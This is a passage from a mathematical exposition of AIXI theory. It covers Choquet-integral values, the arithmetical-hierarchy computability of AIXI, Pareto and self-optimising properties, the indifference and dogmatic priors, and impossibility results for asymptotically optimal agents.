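If the agent always takes action 2, $S$ is 1/3, so the value is $\tfrac23 + \tfrac23 r_{\min}$. Adding an unused reward of 0.75 to the original list would lower this value to 7/6 without changing the preference. Adding any unused reward below 1/2 would reverse the preference. The formula also amounts to using a death state whose reward is $r_{\min}$ instead of 0.

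If the permitted rewards form a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0, then $r_{\min} = 0$ and the Choquet value equals the recursive value. Wyeth and Hutter prove this and call the agreement almost a coincidence. The convention of rewards between 0 and 1 therefore hides how differently the two values handle silence. Under the recursive value, silence is worse than any continuation when every permitted reward is positive, and better than any when every permitted reward is negative. Under the Choquet value, silence is never better than continuing, so there is no incentive to seek termination.

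The Choquet rule also removes the effect of shifting rewards. Adding $d$ to every permitted reward raises $V$ by $d\,S$ and the other term by $d\,(1 - S)$, so every policy gains exactly $d$. The table shows the value of always taking action 2 under each rule, before and after such a shift. The value of always taking action 1 is $1 + d$ in every case.

| Rule | What happens after the percepts stop | Value | Value after the shift |
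|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | The agent keeps its earlier rewards, then gets 0 | 2/3 | $(2 + d)/3$ |
| Iterative | The whole history counts as 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalisation | The possible percepts share the missing probability | 2 | $2 + d$ |
| Choquet, rewards 1 and 2 | The agent keeps its earlier rewards, then gets 1 | 4/3 | $4/3 + d$ |
| Choquet, rewards 0, 1 and 2 | The agent keeps its earlier rewards, then gets 0 | 2/3 | $2/3 + d$ |

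Under normalisation and the Choquet rule, the shift cancels out when the agent compares policies. However, the Choquet rule depends on the list of permitted rewards, which looks even more like a matter of convention than their zero point. Restricting the list to rewards that occur would solve the problem for a single known environment, but not for AIXI, whose mixture contains environments that give every reward on the list.

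### Ignorance as a set of probability distributions

The Choquet integral has another interpretation, from the theory of imprecise probability. In that theory, an agent with too little information for a single probability distribution works with a whole set of them, called a credal set. For a semimeasure $\nu$, the set contains every probability distribution $p$ over infinite sequences with $p(S) \ge \nu(S)$ for all $S$. These are the distributions that result from moving the probability lost at each sequence to any of its continuations. By a theorem of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler that Wyeth and Hutter apply,

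$$\oint f \, d\nu = \min_{p} \int f \, dp,$$

where the minimum is over this set. The agent judges each policy by the least favourable distribution and picks the policy whose worst case is best.

For example, suppose the agent takes action 2 once. The reward is 2 with probability 1/2, and the other half of the probability is missing. If the permitted rewards are 1 and 2, the set contains every distribution that gives the reward of 2 a probability of at least 1/2. The expected reward then lies between 1.5 and 2, and the Choquet rule takes 1.5. Normalisation also selects a distribution from this set, but here it selects the most favourable one, which has an expected reward of 2.

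Wyeth and Hutter concede that their view of semimeasures does not by itself justify pessimism, where an ignorant agent assumes the worst. They suggest that one might instead look for a philosophically justified normalisation. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs. He considers it one line of evidence that pessimism under ignorance may be natural, and says the implications need further study.

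### How far each value is from computable

AIXI is incomputable under all of these rules, but more so under some than others. Leike and Hutter measure the difference with the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies yes-or-no questions by the quantifiers ("there is" and "for all") that precede a condition a program can check.

| Level | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\Sigma^0_1$ | There is a $k$ such that … | Does program $p$ ever halt? |
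| $\Pi^0_1$ | For all $k$, … | Does $p$ run forever? |
| $\Sigma^0_2$ | There is an $n$ such that for all $k$, … | Does $p$ print only finitely many symbols? |
| $\Pi^0_2$ | For all $n$ there is a $k$ such that … | Does $p$ keep printing symbols forever? |

Higher levels add further alternations. A question is $\Delta^0_n$ if it has both a $\Sigma^0_n$ and a $\Pi^0_n$ form. The $\Delta^0_1$ questions are the computable ones. The $\Delta^0_2$ questions are limit computable: a program can give a provisional answer and revise it finitely often until it is right, but the program need not indicate when the answer is final. The halting question is limit computable because a program can answer "no" until $p$ halts and then switch to "yes".

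Limit computability is the highest level an ordinary machine can approach. Beyond it, a machine needs an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions such as whether a program halts. Leike and Hutter require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable because otherwise it could not guide practical research. The requirement is weak because it doesn't limit the running time or provide a way to tell how good the current answer is.

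The recursive value meets the requirement when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Looking one step further ahead never lowers the expected total reward, so a program can approximate that total from below by running more programs for longer. To find the value after a given history, the agent must also divide by the probability of that history, which the program can also approximate only from below. The quotient may go up and down as both estimates rise, but it converges.

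Choosing an action is harder than estimating its value because two actions may tie, and no finite number of increasingly close estimates can show that two values are exactly equal. An agent that must always break ties in the same way therefore needs one more level of the arithmetical hierarchy, $\Delta^0_3$. If the agent only has to come within some $\varepsilon$ of the best value, it can take either of two nearly tied actions, and a limit-computable policy exists. $\varepsilon$ can also shrink to 0 over time at any computable rate.

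Under the iterative value, looking further ahead can also reduce the total, as in the perilous environment, where it fell from 1/2 to 3/8 to 7/32. A high estimate at one horizon therefore proves nothing about the limit, which adds another level of incomputability. This extra level arises only with an infinite horizon. For a fixed lifetime $m$, only one total matters, and a program can approximate it from below.

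| Agent | Optimal policy | Near-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| AIμ in a computable environment that never stops, with computable discounting | $\Delta^0_2$ | $\Delta^0_1$ (computable) |
| AIXI, recursive value | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Delta^0_2$ (limit computable) |
| AIXI, iterative value, finite lifetime | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Delta^0_2$ (limit computable) |
| AIXI, iterative value, discounting | $\Delta^0_4$ | $\Delta^0_3$ |

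These are upper bounds, and the last one is hard to improve. Suppose the observations so far encode a program $p$. The left lever gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The right lever gives a reward of 1 for each new symbol that $p$ prints, and the environment sends nothing while it waits for a symbol. Under the iterative value, the right lever is worth 1 if $p$ keeps printing forever and 0 if it ever stops. Even a roughly optimal agent must therefore decide whether $p$ prints forever. This is a $\Pi^0_2$ question, and no limit-computable method can answer it for every $p$.

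Under the recursive value with $\gamma = 0.99$, the right lever is worth $1 - 0.99^n$ if $p$ prints exactly $n$ symbols. This exceeds 1/2 when $n \geq 69$. The agent can provisionally choose left while it simulates $p$, and switch to right if $p$ prints a 69th symbol.

Leike and Hutter use a choice of this kind to prove a theorem about AIXI. They construct a universal mixture that gives weight 1/2 to an environment with such a choice and weight 1/8 to the original mixture. The correct action then has a value at least 1/8 higher than any other, so a policy within 1/9 of the optimum must take that action and so answer the question. The result holds for specially chosen universal machines, and one could object that nobody would choose such a machine in practice.

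They also show that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine is used. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, an environment could run that program, give reward 0 as long as the agent did what AIXI would do, and give reward 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment would be computable, so it would have some positive weight $w$ in the mixture. AIXI would never deviate, and would learn that its policy gets no reward. But its belief in this environment would never fall below $w$, so deviating would always be worth at least $w$. AIXI would eventually prefer to deviate, which is a contradiction.

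The paper's abstract goes further and states that AIXI is not limit computable, but for the recursive value, the proofs leave this partly open. They show that an exactly optimal agent must answer $\Pi^0_2$ questions in one specially built environment. For AIXI itself, they show only that it must answer $\Sigma^0_1$ questions on some machines, and a limit-computable agent can answer those too.

If the discount weights are computable, normalisation leaves the value at the same level of computability as the recursive value, because the normalised mixture is limit computable. One could instead remove from Solomonoff's predictor every program that eventually stops printing. Leike and Hutter compare the resulting "measure mixture" to the iterative value. On some universal machines this mixture is not limit computable, because it includes only programs that print forever.

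### Negative rewards and approximation from below

Before any percepts arrive, computing the recursive value doesn't require dividing by the probability of a history, and the value is lower semicomputable if rewards are non-negative. Wyeth and Hutter point out that lower semicomputability can fail with negative rewards.

Suppose the permitted rewards are −1 and 0, and each program $p$ has an environment that runs $p$ and sends nothing until $p$ halts. If $p$ halts, the environment sends a reward of −1 at the first step and 0 forever after. With discount weights that add up to 1, the recursive value is $-\gamma_1$ if $p$ halts and 0 if it runs forever.

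If a program could approximate this value from below for every $p$, its estimate would eventually rise above $-\gamma_1$ whenever $p$ runs forever, and never when $p$ halts. One could then list exactly the programs that never halt, which is impossible. Approximating the value from above is easy, because the estimate can start at 0 and drop to $-\gamma_1$ if $p$ halts. If the reward were 1 instead of −1, the estimate would start at 0 and rise to $\gamma_1$ if $p$ halts, so the value would be lower semicomputable again.

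The Choquet rule avoids the problem without a change of sign. It counts silence as a reward of −1 forever, so the estimate can start at −1 and rise to $-\gamma_1$ if $p$ halts. Wyeth and Hutter prove more generally that Choquet values are lower semicomputable for non-negative discounted rewards, and adding a constant extends this to rewards with a lower bound.

The recursive value remains limit computable even when rewards are negative. If all rewards lie between −1 and 0, one can add 1 to each, take the recursive value of the shifted rewards and subtract the share $S$. A program can approximate both quantities from below, so their difference converges, though not from one side. Limit computability is enough for near-optimal AIXI. Lower semicomputability is still useful because it can help prove that a time-bounded version of AIXI converges to the ideal agent.

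## In what sense is AIXI optimal?

By definition, no agent has a higher value than AIXI in the universal mixture ξ. AIXI is therefore Bayes-optimal, meaning that it does as well as possible by the standard of its own initial beliefs. An agent that knew the true environment would usually do better in it, so it would be useful to show that AIXI also performs well by some other standard. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved three further properties of agents that maximise value in a mixture. Leike and Hutter examined these properties in their 2015 paper on universal priors and found that none gave AIXI an objective guarantee.

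### The highest average value

A policy's value in a mixture is the weighted average of its values in the environments that make up the mixture:

$$V^\pi_\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu.$$

No other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior. Genewein and colleagues call this "the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal". AIXI need not get the highest reward in any particular environment.

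In the earlier lever example, left always pays 1/2, while right pays 0 in the stingy environment (probability 16/17) and 1 in the generous one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, three policies have these values:

| Policy | Stingy | Generous | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try right once, then keep to the better lever | 0.45 | 1 | 0.482 |
| Always pull right | 0 | 1 | 0.059 |

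Always pulling left is Bayes-optimal for these beliefs, even if the environment is in fact generous.

### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. If the class contains only the stingy and generous environments, always pulling right is not Pareto optimal, because trying right once does equally well in the generous environment and better in the stingy one. The other two policies in the table are Pareto optimal.

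Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal policy is always Pareto optimal. If another policy did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, its weighted average would be higher, because every environment has a positive weight. But no policy has a higher weighted average than the Bayes-optimal one. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal, and went on to prove a stronger result.

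The stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality, also covers rivals that do better in some environments and worse in others. It requires that the weighted losses from switching to any rival be at least as large as the weighted gains. For example, switching from always pulling left to trying right once gains 0.5 in the generous environment and loses 0.05 in the stingy one. The weighted loss of $0.05 \cdot \tfrac{16}{17} \approx 0.047$ exceeds the weighted gain of $0.5 \cdot \tfrac{1}{17} \approx 0.029$.

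If a rival does worse than AIXI in only one environment, its gain in any other is at most the loss multiplied by the weight of the first environment divided by the weight of the second. With weights of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, a loss of 0.01 allows a gain of at most 0.00125 in an environment that is three bits simpler, and 0.08 in one that is three bits more complex. In an environment seven bits more complex, the limit is 1.28, which has no effect if values lie between 0 and 1.

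Balanced Pareto optimality follows from Bayes-optimality, because the weighted losses minus the weighted gains equal AIXI's value in ξ minus the rival's. The property therefore restates AIXI's definition and depends on the same weights.

### Self-optimising policies

Hutter's other property compares an agent with AIμ, which knows the environment. A policy is self-optimising in a class of environments if its average reward per step approaches AIμ's in every environment of the class as the lifetime grows. The policy may depend on the lifetime. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimising in a class, the agent that maximises value in a mixture over that class is too.

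The proof looks at each policy's shortfall, the amount by which its value falls below the optimum. The Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_\xi$ has the highest weighted average value, so it has the smallest weighted average shortfall. Its shortfall in the true environment μ is one term of that average, and no term is negative. For any rival $\tilde\pi$, this gives

$$V^*_\mu - V^{\pi_\xi}_\mu \;\le\; \frac{1}{w_\mu} \sum_\nu w_\nu \bigl(V^*_\nu - V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu\bigr).$$

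If the rival's shortfall per step shrinks to 0 in every environment, the right side divided by the lifetime shrinks to 0 too, because rewards are bounded. The factor $1/w_\mu$ can be large, about a million for an environment with a complexity of 20 bits, so the guarantee may be uninformative unless the lifetime is very long.

Hutter applied the theorem to MDPs that are ergodic in a weaker sense than usual, meaning that some policy, but not necessarily every policy, visits every state infinitely often. A self-optimising policy for this class acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ of its $m$ steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then does what would be best if the estimates were correct. If $m$ is a million, it explores for about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the total. The errors in its estimates shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so they are also of the order of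 1%.

The same method works with discounting if the effective horizon grows without limit, as it does for weights of $1/t^2$. Exploration then takes up a shrinking share of the future that the agent cares about. Geometric discounting does not meet this condition because its effective horizon is constant.

AIXI's own class of environments is too large for the theorem to apply. It contains an environment in which pulling the left lever first gives reward 1 forever and pulling the right lever first gives reward 0 forever, whatever the agent does afterwards. It also contains the same environment with the levers swapped. If a policy pulls left first with probability $p$, its expected average reward is $p$ in one environment and $1-p$ in the other. It can't approach 1 in both, so no policy is self-optimising in AIXI's class.

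The discounted version of the theorem judges an agent only by what it can still achieve after its actual history. An agent already in hell has no shortfall by this measure, so the trap is not a counterexample. But Leike and Hutter point out that the class of all computable environments has no self-optimising policies in this sense either.

In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike describes the discounted theorem as a source of great confusion, because Hutter's book was not explicit about where the histories come from. The theorem implies that a Bayesian agent ends up acting optimally only if there are rival policies that approach the optimum on the histories the Bayesian agent itself produces. If another policy produces the histories, the theorem shows only that the Bayesian agent would act well if it took over afterwards.

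### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter proved that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal. AIXI has this property, but so does an agent that tries to minimize its reward.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some policy $\tilde\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi$ everywhere and better somewhere. The two must then act differently after some history $h'$ that both can produce, and this must happen at a step $k$ from which some discount weight remains. Now consider an environment μ that works as follows:

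- During the first $k-1$ steps, it returns the percepts in $h'$, whatever the agent does.
- If the action at step $k$ is the one that $\pi$ takes after $h'$, it gives reward 1 forever.
- If the action at step $k$ is any other, it gives reward 0 forever.

Both policies collect the same rewards before step $k$. From then on $\pi$ is in heaven and $\tilde\pi$ is in hell, so

$$V^\pi_\mu - V^{\tilde\pi}_\mu = \frac{1}{\Gamma_1} \sum_{t=k}^{\infty} \gamma_t (1 - 0) = \frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1} > 0.$$

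This contradicts the assumption that $\tilde\pi$ does at least as well everywhere. A program for μ has to store only one finite history and one action, so μ is computable even if $\pi$ is not.

In the lever example, always pulling right was worse than trying right once. The two policies first differ after a right pull that pays 0. Suppose the class also contains an environment that pays 0 at the first step, and then 1 forever if the second pull is right or 0 forever if it is left. Always pulling right has a value of 0.9 there and trying right once has a value of 0, so trying right once no longer rules out always pulling right. A policy that switches to left only after two right pulls that pay 0 still rules out always pulling right, because it does equally well in the generous environment and the new one, and better in the stingy one. But it no longer does so if the class also contains an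 environment with the same test at the third pull, and the class of all computable environments contains such an environment for every step.

Leike later extended the theorem to stochastic policies. In that version, μ rewards an action that $\pi$ takes with higher probability than the policy it is compared with. The environments in the proof are finite-state POMDPs, so restricting the class to such POMDPs would not make Pareto optimality more informative.

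### A universal machine that makes every action equally good

Balanced Pareto optimality does distinguish between policies, but it depends on the weights, which depend on the universal machine $U$. Leike and Hutter built universal machines that give AIXI extremely bad weights.

Their indifference prior is for an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. It comes from a machine $U'$ on which every program begins with $m$ extra bits $s_1 \dots s_m$. If $s_k$ is 1, the machine swaps the agent's two actions at step $k$. It then runs the rest of the program on $U$. All $2^m$ strings of extra bits have the same weight, so the mixture is

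$$\xi'(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}) = 2^{-m} \sum_{s \in \{0,1\}^m} \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, s).$$

The agent's actions do not appear on the right side because, whatever the agent does, the possible patterns of swaps turn its actions into each possible sequence exactly once. For each program that rewards action 0 at some step, another with equal weight rewards action 1 there. Learning doesn't help the agent, because finding out whether its first action was swapped gives no information about whether its second will be.

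All policies are therefore optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. With more than two actions, the machine can rotate them instead of swapping them. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer. The result fails if the agent lives longer than the $m$ steps the machine was built for.

### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior also makes an AIXI agent with an infinite lifetime follow any chosen computable policy $\pi$, however bad, by assigning a high probability to hell if the agent deviates from $\pi$.

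Leike and Hutter start from an ordinary universal mixture ξ and define an environment ρ. As long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do, ρ produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. From the first deviation onwards, it gives reward 0 forever. A program can approximate ρ from below because it can do so for ξ and can compute $\pi$ to check for deviations. For a small $\varepsilon > 0$, the new mixture is

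$$\xi' = \tfrac12\, \rho + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\, \xi.$$

This is still a universal mixture. It contains ξ, so every environment keeps a positive weight, and the weights are allowed to add up to less than 1.

Suppose the agent has obeyed $\pi$ throughout the history $h$. Both parts of the mixture gave this history the same probability, so by Bayes' rule the weight of ρ is now

$$\frac{\tfrac12\, \rho(h)}{\tfrac12\, \rho(h) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\, \xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon},$$

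and the weight of ξ is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. These numbers don't depend on $h$. Obedience never produces evidence about what disobedience would bring, so the threat stays as credible as it was at the start.

The agent then compares two options:

- If it continues to follow $\pi$, both parts of the mixture predict the same rewards, so it expects $V^\pi_\xi(h)$.
- If it deviates, it gets 0 under ρ and at most 1 under ξ. This is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than ε.

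$\pi$'s action is therefore the only optimal one as long as $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ exceeds ε. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI assigns the threat a probability of about 99% and values any deviation at less than 0.01. If $\pi$ always pulls a lever that gives a reward of 1/2, AIXI does too, even if ξ assigns probability 1 to the other lever giving a reward of 1.

If obedience becomes nearly worthless, AIXI has little to lose and may deviate. Any reward above 0 after it deviates refutes ρ, and from then on AIXI acts on ξ alone.

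Leike and Hutter give an example in which an agent predicts bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. Suppose $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for $\pi$, AIXI also gets only a third of them right, while random guessing would get half. For an agent that has learned the pattern, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of obedience is lowest just after a correct prediction, when it is $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma+\gamma^2) \approx 0.30$. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 is therefore small enough to keep that agent obedient.

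An agent that looks only one step ahead does succeed at this task. Leike and Hutter explain that such an agent is too hedonistic for a threat of hell to deter it. Their theorem's condition gives a more exact reason. When $\pi$ is about to make a wrong prediction, the value of obeying it over a single step is almost zero, which is below ε, so the theorem no longer applies.

A dogmatic prior can likewise keep AIXI on any lever, or in any loop of states, that gives a nonzero expected reward. Two corollaries generalize this result. For any computable policy and any chosen margin, there is a universal machine on which AIXI's value is within that margin of the policy's value in every environment. If the lifetime is finite, for every deterministic policy there is a universal machine on which AIXI must follow that policy to the end.

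We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the weights used to judge it. Suppose AIXI's first action is to pull left. A new mixture can give weight $1-\varepsilon$ to an environment where pulling left first leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. AIXI's weighted average value is then at most $\varepsilon$, while any policy with a different first action gets at least $1-\varepsilon$. A policy can therefore be balanced Pareto optimal under one machine and get almost the worst possible score under another.

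Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a third construction, the Gödel prior, which targets AIXItl, Hutter's time-bounded version of AIXI. AIXItl runs only programs with a proof that they never overstate the value of their own policies. The prior is based on a machine that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic while it runs and, if it finds one, outputs a claimed value of 2, which is impossibly high. If arithmetic is consistent, this never happens and the machine behaves normally. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so no program on this machine can be proved in arithmetic to meet AIXItl's requirement, and AIXItl has no programs to run.

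### The same proofs with punishments instead of rewards

Leike and Hutter assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and their proofs use percepts with rewards of exactly 0 and 1. In this range, 0 is both the worst reward and the value of silence. The following adaptation to rewards between −1 and 0 is new, though it is derived from the published proofs.

| Result | What the proof requires of rewards | With rewards in $[-1, 0]$ |
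|---|---|---|
| AIXI is Pareto optimal and balanced Pareto optimal | Every policy has a value | Unchanged |
| A mixture agent is self-optimising if any policy is | A bounded range | Unchanged |
| Every policy is Pareto optimal | Two different rewards that an environment can repeat forever | Holds with 0 and −1 in place of 1 and 0 |
| Indifference prior | Every policy has a value | Unchanged |
| Dogmatic prior | Deviation leads to the worst outcome | Holds if hell gives −1, but not if it gives 0 or falls silent |

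Suppose we subtract 1 from every reward in ξ but leave the dogmatic prior's punishment for deviation at 0 forever. The punishment is then the best possible outcome. Deviating is worth at least $-\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, so permanent obedience stops being optimal once its value falls below that bound. A threat to stop sending percepts fails in the same way because silence also counts as 0.

The theorem holds again if ρ gives −1 forever after a deviation. Deviating is then worth at most

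$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \cdot (-1) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \cdot 0 = -\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} < -1 + \varepsilon.$$

AIXI therefore obeys as long as obedience is worth more than $-1+\varepsilon$. This looks like the old condition moved down by 1, but the two are not equivalent. Let $S$ again be the discounted share of future steps at which the agent expects a percept. The shift changes the value of obedience from $V$ to $V - S$, so the new condition amounts to

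$$V + (1 - S) > \varepsilon.$$

The old condition was $V > \varepsilon$. Under the shifted rewards, the expectation of missing percepts also counts towards meeting the condition. Suppose AIXI expects no reward from following $\pi$ on the old scale, but expects percepts to be missing for 5% of its discounted future. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the theorem guarantees that AIXI follows $\pi$ under the new rewards, but not under the old ones.

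If every permitted reward is positive, say between 0.4 and 0.6, an environment that ends is worse than a hell that gives 0.4 forever, so silence is the stronger threat.

The theorems about Bayes-optimality and Pareto optimality still hold when the rewards are shifted, but they may then apply to a different policy. Subtracting 1 from every reward can change which action is best, as it can in the perilous environment, because AIXI's mixture also loses probability. Which policy is Bayes-optimal therefore depends on the zero point of the rewards as well as on the universal machine.

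### Looking for a natural machine

The results on bad priors show that some universal machines produce bad agents, but not that a machine someone might reasonably choose would do so. Leike and Hutter call their machines unnatural and suggest that these failures could guide the search for a natural one.

Solomonoff's predictor depends less on the choice of a natural machine. It receives the correct symbol whatever it predicted, so a bad machine causes only a limited number of extra errors. AIXI gets no such feedback about actions it never takes. Leike and Hutter conclude that no comparable invariance theorem can hold for AIXI.

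One proposal is to fix a reference machine $U$ and allow only machines $U'$ for which there are short compilers in both directions. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the compilers for their own constructions, leaving out a constant:

| Prior | Extra bits to run $U'$ on $U$ | Extra bits to run $U$ on $U'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | $K(U) + K(m)$ | $m$ |
| Dogmatic | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ | $-\log_2 \varepsilon$, rounded up |

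A limit on compiler length could exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since an agent that lives for a million steps needs a compiler of up to a million bits. The limit is much less effective against the dogmatic prior. The compiler from $U$ to $U'$ takes only 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 20 bits for $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. If $\pi$ is as simple as "always pull left", the compiler from $U'$ to $U$ is short too. Leike and Hutter themselves object that the proposal only moves the arbitrary choice from $U'$ to the reference machine.

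In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to do without a reference machine, using the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. He starts with a reasonable machine and a string of a million random bits, to which the machine gives a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A bad machine prints this string if its input is 0, and if the input starts with 1, it runs the rest on the reasonable machine. The bad machine is just as universal, but it gives the string a probability above 1/2. It needs one extra bit to imitate the reasonable machine, while the reasonable machine needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one.

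To turn this into a measure, he considered a random walk among universal machines. After a machine reads one random bit, it acts like some other machine on the rest of its input, and the walk moves to that machine. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares could serve as weights, and natural machines would have large weights.

Müller proved that no such shares exist. He constructed a sequence of universal machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$ in which the walk goes from $M_i$ to $M_{i+1}$ with probability $1 - 2^{-i}$. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that starts at $M_1$ has at least this chance of following the sequence forever and never returning to $M_1$.

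Stable shares exist for some restricted sets of machines, but the choice of set is again arbitrary, because applying a suitable computable renaming to all the outputs gives another set that is just as good. Müller argues that any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will face this ambiguity. For machines that generate environments, one such renaming exchanges the codes for rewards 0 and 1, which turns the heaven environment into the hell environment.

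Müller's idea might not have excluded the dogmatic prior even if it had worked. His bad machine is hard to imitate because it contains a million random bits, whereas a machine with a dogmatic prior for a simple policy has no such bits.

### Optimal relative to a prior

In his 2005 book, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI "to be universally optimal". Leike argues in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the results on bad priors seriously challenge this, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of prior.

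Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, also define AIXI's optimality relative to the universal prior. They differ mainly in how much they value this kind of optimality. They consider the prior well motivated from first principles and treat AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence, but they concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice and that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for AI systems meant to be useful in ours.

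AIXI is optimal relative to its own mixture, but this kind of optimality implies little about how well an agent will perform. Any agent that maximises value in a mixture is optimal relative to that mixture, including one with a dogmatic prior that gets two thirds of its predictions wrong. To set AIXI apart, we would need a reason to prefer its prior. Simplicity is a partial reason, but a dogmatic prior can also be simple.

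Restricting the class of environments helps more. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally, whatever its prior weights, if its mixture contains only ergodic MDPs and its effective horizon grows without limit. If the horizon is bounded, however, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in this class.

Genewein and colleagues suggest another possible remedy, training an approximate universal agent on as much data as possible from interesting sources. The posterior calculation for the dogmatic prior shows when this could work. Records of obedience leave the threat as credible as before, but a single record of an unpunished deviation refutes it. But a more carefully constructed prior could limit the threat of hell to deviations that occur after the data ends, and then no earlier data would count against it.

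## Can any agent learn to act optimally in every computable environment?

AIXI can stop exploring while a better action is still available, and its value then stays below the optimum forever. One could require that a learning agent's value approach the optimum over time in every computable environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines this requirement in two ways, and later work added a third.

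### Three ways to approach the optimum

The shortfall of a policy $\pi$ at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t = V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}),$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history that $\pi$ itself has produced in the true environment $\mu$. A policy is

- strongly asymptotically optimal if $\delta_t$ tends to 0 with probability 1,
- weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_t$ tends to 0 with probability 1,
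- asymptotically optimal in mean if the expected value of $\delta_t$ tends to 0,

in each case for every environment in the class. The strong version implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other.

Suppose a good lever always gives a reward of 1, a bad lever always gives a reward of 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent about to pull the bad lever has a shortfall of at least 0.1. The four agents below pull the good lever except as stated.

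| When the agent pulls the bad lever | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | no | no | yes |
| At step $t$ with probability $1/t$ | yes | yes | yes |
| Twice in a row, starting at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ | no | yes | yes |
| From step $2^n$ to step $2^{n+1}-1$, with probability $1/n$ for each $n$ | no | yes | no |

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses the fixed schedule in the top row. The shortfall returns to at least 0.1 at every power of 2, but those steps become so rare that the average shortfall tends to zero. The agent that decides afresh at each step has a shortfall of at most $1/t$, because value is an expectation taken before the agent draws its action. The agent that pulls twice is committed to the second pull once it has made the first, so its shortfall at that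 point is at least 0.1. This happens infinitely often, because $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ has no finite sum. In the last row, a bad stretch takes up about half of the agent's steps so far. Such stretches become less and less likely but never stop occurring, so the average shortfall keeps jumping back up.

### Why AIXI fails

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 and returned to the problem in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). As Lattimore and Hutter describe the result, no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is weakly asymptotically optimal in this class, because it eventually stops exploring. Unlike the dogmatic prior, this failure does not require a specially built universal machine.

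Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work through a small case. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, or else it never pays. The agent gives probability 1/2 to "never" and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ With $\gamma = 0.9$, trying action 1 at step 0 is worthwhile. It pays immediately with probability 1/4, so the plan of trying it once has a value of

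$$0.25 \cdot 1 + 0.75 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

compared with 0.5 for never trying.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every $i$ up to 100 and raises the probability of "never" to 102/103. Even if every remaining alternative were worth the maximum of 1, another try would be worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103} \cdot 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \approx 0.455.$$

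The agent therefore never tries action 1 again, because taking action 0 gives it no new information. By the same bound, any failed try from step 9 onwards is the last. If action 1 starts to give reward at step 1,000, the agent has a shortfall of 1/2 at every step after that, so it meets none of the three definitions.

### The impossibility theorem

The problem is not peculiar to Bayesian agents. Lattimore and Hutter considered deterministic policies in the class of all deterministic computable environments, with rewards from 0 to 1, and proved three negative results:

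1. If the discount weights are computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
2. No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.
3. With weights $\gamma_k = \frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, no policy at all is weakly asymptotically optimal.

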